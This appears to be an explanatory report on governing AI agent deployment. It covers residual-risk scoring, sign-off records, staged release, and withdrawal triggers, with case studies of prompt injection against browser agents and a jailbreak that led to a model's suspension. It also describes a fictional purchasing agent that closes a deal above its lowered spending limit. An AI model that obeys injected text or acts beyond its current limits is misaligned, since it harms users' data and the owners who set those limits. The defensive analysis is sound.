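In the evaluation by Tripathi and colleagues, the software intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. They distinguish between a wrong decision and a correct decision based on false information, such as a confidential document that someone has labelled as public. Either can lead to a policy violation, but their formal guarantees cover only the decision, not the accuracy of the information behind it. For the email agent, the most important information to get right is who sent the message.

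Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, instead calculate the residual risk of one path from an initial failure to a loss. In the email agent, hostile text might corrupt the model's input, the model might then choose the wrong action, and the reply might carry out the data. Their formula is

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat occurs, R is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how feasible the attack is. S is the severity of the final loss, and A measures how far the damage spreads. K is the effectiveness of the controls:

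K = chance of catastrophe without the controls / chance of catastrophe with them

Karim and colleagues calculate these two chances with a Markov model, in which the system moves at given rates between states such as safe, compromised, detected and contained. Suppose 80% of successful attacks on the email agent lead to a large leak if there is no alarm, and 10% do if there is one. K is then 8, so the alarm divides the risk by eight. Using the model is better than asking an expert to rate the alarm from one to five, because the company can check the model's rates against timed shutdown drills.

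The final score is easier to misread because it looks like a sum of money. Karim and colleagues report a residual risk of 2,563,283 for a simulated warehouse robot, but they warn that the scores are only for comparisons and aren't in units of money or physical damage. K was about 1.5 in that case, and the controls still left a 51% chance of catastrophe on the simulated path.

The method also scores only the paths an analyst has described, so a control gets no credit for any others. This undervalues limits such as the restricted database account. The score is useful for comparing two alarms on a known path, but it shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether to release the agent. Tripathi and colleagues apply hard limits before scores, and that order suits the release decision better.

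### The cost of refusing

Refusing to deploy the agent would cost the American company $300,000 a year in savings. Some risk would remain, because employees also send records to the wrong people and fall for fraud. A fair comparison weighs the agent's losses against those of the process it would replace, but a company can't make that comparison if it has never counted its employees' mistakes.

Companies also worry about falling behind. In a survey for the third quarter of 2026, Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that AI-driven competitive displacement and miscalculated AI strategy had both entered the top five emerging risks for enterprises. Miscalculated strategy could mean moving too fast as well as too slowly. The survey measured companies' concerns, so it is not evidence that those without agents are losing business.

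Yet by December 2025, Gartner had also advised companies to block AI browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes three of its analysts as writing that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the block should last until companies can manage the risks adequately, and longer in organisations with a low risk tolerance.

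Gartner's advice was reasonable for a product whose possible harms are hard to list and limit. But it predates the 2026 tests in which no browser injection succeeded against several Anthropic models with their safeguards on, so a company that followed it should look at the evidence again. Gartner's analysts also worried that the browser would book the wrong flights, or that employees would have it complete their security training, and better resistance to injection would not address those concerns.

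Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing the AI services behind each browser. A company could combine the two approaches by banning AI browsers on computers that reach sensitive systems and allowing them elsewhere. It should also write down what would lift the ban, such as the browser withstanding a test by skilled attackers, because "adequately managed" is vague enough for the person in charge to interpret freely.

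A company can refuse to run its own agent, but it can't easily stop other people from using theirs. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents are starting to use companies' services. Some of the email company's 3,000 daily messages may therefore come from agents, even if employees answer every one.

### Who signs, and what

A private company can copy the US government's formal authorisation process if it chooses the right person to sign. The signer should control enough money to pay for the stated worst case and have the power to stop the agent. They should not earn a bonus for releasing the agent on time.

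The record for the email agent might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the signature covers | This model version, these eight plans, this database account and these limits |
| Largest stated loss | 500 customer records, with about a 2% chance that an attack exposes more |
| Losses without a ceiling | False promises in replies, and serious harm from a single leaked record |
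| Who bears the loss | Customers, the company and, up to the policy limit, its insurer |
| What the signer assumes | The hourly counter, the alarm and the shutdown don't share a flaw |
| When the acceptance ends | After six months, or at once if the model, a tool or a limit changes |

The expiry date guards against what happened at AISI, where an approval for weaker models stayed in use as the models improved. A signer will most want to leave out the entry on losses that have no upper limit. If the signer isn't willing to accept that replies may contain false promises, the company should go back to fixed templates before release.

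Acceptance is also worth little if the signer can't withdraw it. Reid and colleagues describe a fictional company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The system has to check every consequential action against the current limits.

### Singapore's thresholds

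*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a framework that Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, helped develop. A central governance team keeps a register of risks, which developers score from one to five for impact and likelihood. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for both, and the risks that reach them need controls. For a fictional research assistant, thresholds of three for impact and four for likelihood reduced 38 possible risks to 10, for which the framework recommended 17 controls.

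Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that no list of controls is likely to neutralise every threat. The organisation must therefore judge the risk that remains and add more measures if that risk is unacceptable.

The thresholds could exclude the risks that matter most here. Under the research assistant's thresholds, a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of three would drop out before anyone considered controls for it. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping a risk in the register only if research or a real case supports it, which leaves out attacks that nobody has described. An organisation can still consider such attacks when it judges the residual risk, but the framework offers little help in doing so. The email company could use the register to choose controls once it has set a limit on its losses.

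### The EU's test

For systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and then control those it can't eliminate.

A provider needs a list of hazards to judge each one separately, but the overall risk also includes hazards missing from the list. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 9(3) of the EU AI Act limits the test of acceptable risk to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. A provider probably still has to consider unlisted attacks, since restricting an agent's access reduces the harm from those too.

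The provisions quoted here don't specify how much risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argues that the test in the Commission's original draft was unworkable, and supports amendments that would have added reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The final text refers to what is reasonable and technically feasible, but a provider still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and defend that decision. A recorded limit on losses would be easier to defend than a score.

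Providers have more time to prepare for these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education or credit assessment, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. An agent that answers questions about orders probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that sorts job applications probably is.

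### Approving plans instead of agents

Reid and colleagues explain that conventional risk management requires assessors to list the full scope of each new activity and assess it before deployment. Nobody can list everything that an agent with a broad task might do. Many agents never get beyond the experimental phase because assessors won't approve behaviour that they can't describe or guarantee.

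Companies usually solve this by restricting the agent until it fits the assessment, as the email company did. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that most agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks and strict limits. It was not yet clear what a more independent agent would be good for in that role. Companies that restrict their agents this way give up uses that need more freedom.

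Reid and colleagues also mention, without recommending it, having the agent submit its plans for approval. The assessor would then judge a particular series of actions instead of everything the agent might do. This wouldn't work for each of 3,000 emails a day, but the email company already applies the same idea to its eight fixed plans, approving each one once and using it thousands of times. If an internal agent writes 40 new plans a day, a manager who spends five minutes on each would need three hours and 20 minutes a day. That is a lot of time, but it may be justified if the plans involve large sums.

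An approved plan protects the company only if software stops the agent from departing from it. Even then, hostile text can change a value inside the plan, as it can with CaMeL, so the approver should see the final values of any action that can't be undone. A second model could do some of the reviewing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* describes one that Google introduced in December 2025 to check whether an agent's plan matches what the user wants. It receives no third-party content, so an attacker can't address it directly, but it can still misjudge a plan.

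Reid and colleagues also suggest treating an agent more like an apprentice, who earns trust through a record of good work. They note that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody can discipline an AI system or hold it accountable for what it does. A good record is better evidence about accidents than about attacks, since an attacker can wait until the agent has earned more access.

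## Releasing in stages and withdrawing

Once the manager has signed, the email company could let the agent answer all 3,000 messages on the first day, or it could start with 30. In a staged release, an organisation begins with few users and few permitted actions, and adds more only after meeting conditions it wrote down in advance. This lets it learn how the agent behaves in real use while a mistake can harm only a few people.

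### Stages for the email agent

The company might plan four stages, with the first three lasting 30 days each:

| Stage | Emails a day | What the agent may do | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Write drafts, which employees check and send | No draft contains another customer's data |
| 2 | 30 | Send replies about order status | Staff have read all 900 replies, and a surprise drill stopped the agent within 30 minutes |
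| 3 | 300 | Follow all eight plans, but issue no refunds | Paid attackers have spent 100 hours on the live agent without obtaining a hidden code |
| 4 | 3,000 | Follow all eight plans, with capped refunds | – |

The company should pick the emails for each stage at random. If it gives the agent the easiest 1%, it will learn little about the other 99%.

Developers often release a system to trusted users first. This helps against jailbreaks but much less against prompt injection, because a trusted user's agent reads the same hostile web pages as anyone else's. For injection, the sites and accounts the agent can reach matter more than who is using it.

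At every stage, the company logs each email, the plan the model chose, the records the program read and the reply somewhere the agent can't write to. Logging has drawbacks. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs" with customers. The email agent's logs would contain customer records, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the database.

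### What a quiet pilot shows

Suppose 1,000 people use an agent for 30 days without an incident. That is 30,000 user-days, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as

3 / 30,000 = 1 incident per 10,000 user-days

With a million users, that would be 100 incidents a day. More generally, the number of incidents that a clean stage can't rule out in the next stage is

3 × (user-days in the next stage / user-days in the clean stage)

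A company that doubles its user-days could see six incidents in the next stage, and one that multiplies them by ten could see 30. Going straight from 1,000 users to a million could bring 3,000 incidents in the next 30 days.

These figures hold only if the company noticed every incident in the pilot. If it would catch only one in five, the true rate could be one per 2,000 user-days, or 500 incidents a day with a million users. The calculation also treats every user-day as independent, although one person's days resemble each other. If the danger depends on the user's habits, such as letting the agent read a particular forum, the pilot has tested 1,000 cases, not 30,000. Up to 0.3% of users could then be vulnerable, or 3,000 in a million.

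Attackers may also ignore a pilot. Suppose an attack costs a criminal $10,000 to develop, compromises 10% of users, and earns $5 from each compromised user. It would earn $500 against 1,000 users and $500,000 against a million, so a criminal who discovers it during the pilot has a good reason to wait until the system has more users. OpenAI writes that its browser agent becomes a "higher-value target" as it helps people get more done. The email company should therefore pay people to attack the system in stage 3 and keep its limits outside the model in every stage.

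### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic widened access to its browser agent over about a year, publishing a lower attack success rate at each step. But it also changed the test:

| Date | Release | Test | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot with 1,000 subscribers | Anthropic's first set of attacks | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025 | Beta for everyone on the Max plan | Adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 10.7% with the old setup, 1.4% with the new one |
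| 2026 | General release on all paid plans | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, 0% for Opus 5 with newer ones |

When Anthropic began its Claude for Chrome pilot, about one test attack in nine still succeeded. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that Anthropic blocked the agent from financial sites, made users confirm purchases, and admitted that it had to fix more vulnerabilities before a general release. AI News' *Anthropic pilots Claude for Chrome with safety controls* adds that the company advised participants to avoid medical and legal matters. The pilot was sensible given what Anthropic knew, because the company limited the number of people exposed and much of what an attacker could reach, and told users that the defences were incomplete.

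In November, Anthropic cited its improved results as a reason to open the agent to all Max subscribers. In a fair comparison, the rate fell from 10.7% to 1.4%, mostly because of better safeguards. With the older model Sonnet 4, the new safeguards alone reduced the rate to 2.0%. The figures of 11.2% and about 1% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement.

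Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later reported that Opus 4.5, which had scored 1.4% in November, scored 16.7% on the harder test with the best safeguards of that time. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had also switched on extended thinking and changed how it graded attacks, but most of the apparent safety in November seems to have depended on who was attacking.

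Anthropic could have suspected this in November. Nasr and colleagues had already broken defences that looked nearly perfect in their designers' tests, and Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". A wider beta for Max subscribers was defensible with that warning. But Anthropic opened the beta to all paying subscribers on 18 December, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, and the 1.4% was weak support for expanding access that quickly.

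The evidence for the general release was much better. Besides the clean results for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, only 0.3% of attacks on Fable 5 got past the newer safeguards, all in low-severity scenarios. But Anthropic also began letting the agent act without needing approval for each step. When a company adds users and autonomy at the same time, it can't easily tell which one caused a later problem. None of these tests would have caught the forged click that Manifold Security demonstrated.

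Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a much lower rate, below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, but this comes from an internal test that combines techniques already known to work.

### OpenAI's Atlas

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote within days that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* announced that Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could use the agent in preview immediately. Enterprises and universities got Atlas only if their administrators enabled it. OpenAI limited early access to the agent by subscription type, whereas Anthropic had also capped the number of users.

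OpenAI knew that attacks would get through, so its decision depended on limiting the damage and responding quickly. It offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode, in which the agent pauses on sensitive sites if the user looks at something else. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, praised the logged-out mode. But when he tried Watch Mode on GitHub and a banking site, Atlas carried on after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick trial, but a company that relies on a control should find such a fault before its users do. Fortune (2025) reported that users were already sharing successful injections, including one that used hidden "copy to clipboard" actions.

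By December, OpenAI was using an automated attacker to search continuously for new injections. The attacker generates an injection, a simulator runs the browser agent against it, and the attacker uses the agent's reasoning to plan its next attempt. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage over them. After the attacker found a new class of injection, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against it and released that version to all Atlas users.

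This is a good way to keep testing after release, but it doesn't show how safe the agent has become. OpenAI declined to say whether the changes had measurably reduced successful injections, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*. Fast repairs also come too late for the first victims. Given what OpenAI knew in October, a smaller preview would have been better, because OpenAI could have found the faults in its controls while exposing fewer people.

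OpenAI later added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off live browsing, agent mode and other functions that could leak data. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out that the setting can't stop prompt injections. It still lets organisations withdraw the riskiest functions while keeping the rest of the product.

OpenAI discontinued Atlas on 9 July 2026 and moved its functions into ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project across a user's connected applications (PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* (2026)). BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* describes the change as part of a wider reorganisation of ChatGPT. A company that approved Atlas should not assume that approval covers ChatGPT Work, which may have access to far more of its data.

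### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. The immediate reason was that the US Commerce Department had barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

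The government's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. It understood the cause to be a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two explanations are compatible, since a jailbreak is more worrying if a hostile military might use it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress the order rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports.

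Accounts of the final hours conflict. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved the release, while an official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and gone ahead anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026).

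Anthropic's release was defensible given what the company knew. It had said publicly that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and AISI had already found one. But the two sides had evidently not agreed on how to respond to each kind of jailbreak, so they had to improvise a negotiation on a Friday afternoon over an event that Anthropic had expected.

The government had some reason to act before it fully understood the report, but its order was too broad. It cut off harmless uses, allied countries and Anthropic's own staff because of a weakness in one kind of request. Anthropic said on the same day that other public models could find the same flaws, a claim officials could have checked before acting. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at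 Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, over 100 of them according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that the government kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

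Companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to the model within five hours of the letter. An agent's owner therefore needs a plan for losing its supplier's model within hours. Switching to another model isn't a complete plan, because the agent may not have been tested with it.

### Anthropic's pause before release

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers were good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The same essay announced a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, provisionally until January.

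Anthropic made this decision when it would cause the least disruption, before any customer depended on the new models. Tying the pause to a condition also makes more sense than choosing a date, since nobody knows how long the improvements will take. But the condition needs a test and a pass mark. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a company resumed releases because its classifiers had improved or because it was losing sales.

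Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence that caution is good for business, because rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption also circulated that weekend.

### Setting withdrawal triggers

A withdrawal trigger is an observation, fixed before release, that obliges the organisation to restrict or remove the feature. AI developers already use a related idea, thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies, and that the policies METR first studied all set such thresholds. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have all leading developers pause certain work whenever one of them found a dangerous capability, and resume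 only after analysing it and taking adequate precautions. A company that deploys an agent needs triggers it can observe in its own system.

For each trigger, the email company should write down who acts, how fast, and what they switch off:

| Observation | Who acts | How fast | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a fake customer record | Software | At once | The whole agent |
| A customer reports receiving someone else's data | Any employee on duty | Within 30 minutes | The whole agent |
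| Ten or more customers complain of wrong replies in a day | The support manager | Within an hour | The plan that produced most of them |
| A newly published attack works on a test copy | The security engineer | The same day | The affected input, such as attachments |
| The alarm misses a test read | Software | At once | The whole agent |
| The supplier withdraws or replaces the model | Software | Before the next email | The whole agent |

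The person on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. Before restarting it, the company should find the cause, fix it and repeat the relevant tests. After a confirmed leak, the manager must also sign a new safety case.

A single leaked record is enough to stop the agent, but complaints need a higher threshold because some are normal. Suppose customers complain of three wrong replies a day on average, independently of each other. If the trigger is six complaints in a day, the company will have a false alarm about every 12 days, and staff will soon ignore it. With a trigger of ten, false alarms come about once in two and a half years. If a fault then triples the normal rate to nine a day, the chance of reaching ten on any given day is about 41%, so the company will typically notice within two or three days, which is acceptable for wrong replies but far too slow for leaks.

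Staff may hesitate to stop the agent over an alarm that is probably false. The American company from the earlier example saves about $820 a day with its agent. If a compromise would cost it another $50,000, then stopping for a day is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real compromise exceeds

$820 / $50,000 = 1.6%

So an alarm that is false 19 times out of 20 still justifies a day's stop.

### Changes that reopen the decision

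The manager approved a particular system, and some changes make the evidence for it out of date even if nothing has gone wrong:

- **A new model.** The company repeats its adaptive tests, even for a minor update.
- **A new tool.** The analyst updates the threat model before the agent can use the tool.
- **A new data source.** The company asks who can write to it and what an attacker could learn from it. A shared folder, for example, might let suppliers send the agent instructions.
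- **A newly published class of attack.** The security engineer tries it on a copy of the system that holds only fake records. If it defeats a limit outside the model, the agent stays off until the company has repaired that limit.

The agent also returns to an earlier stage after each change. If only the model has changed, a few days of drafts may be enough. If the agent gets a new tool that can send messages, it should start with the smallest group again.

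Automatic updates make this difficult. When OpenAI gave every Atlas user a newly trained agent, it probably improved their security, but a company that had tested the old version had no results for the new one. The email company should ask its supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. If it can't get either, it should run a small set of tests every day and respond to any unexplained change in the results as it would to a new model.

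### How triggers fail

A trigger can't work if nobody observes the event, as when an attacker reads only real customers' records. The company can have staff compare a random sample of replies with the records they should contain, and ask customers to report anything odd. If staff check 30 of the 3,000 replies a day, they have a 1% chance of catching any particular leak, but they would probably catch a fault that affects one reply in 100 within a few days.

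Commercial pressure is a danger even when the observation is clear. The person who has to stop the agent may work for someone whose bonus depends on the agent, or the company may be about to report its results. A company can also weaken a commitment before it applies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. There can be good reasons to change a trigger, such as too many false alarms, but someone outside the product team should have to approve the change in writing, and it should never take effect while an alarm is unresolved.

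Users may also come to depend on the feature. After the government's order, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered from the loss of the models. The email company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If an employee needs five minutes for each message, answering all 3,000 takes 250 hours of work a day, which requires about 31 people. If the company has kept only ten of them, they can answer 960 messages, and more than 2,000 customers a day go without a reply. Some of those customers may be reporting stolen cards.

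A manager in that position will look for reasons to think the alarm is false. The company should therefore decide before release how it would manage without the agent. It could keep more staff, arrange for temporary help, or use a simple program without a language model to move urgent messages to the front of the queue. It should also occasionally switch the agent off for a day when nothing is wrong, to test the plan.
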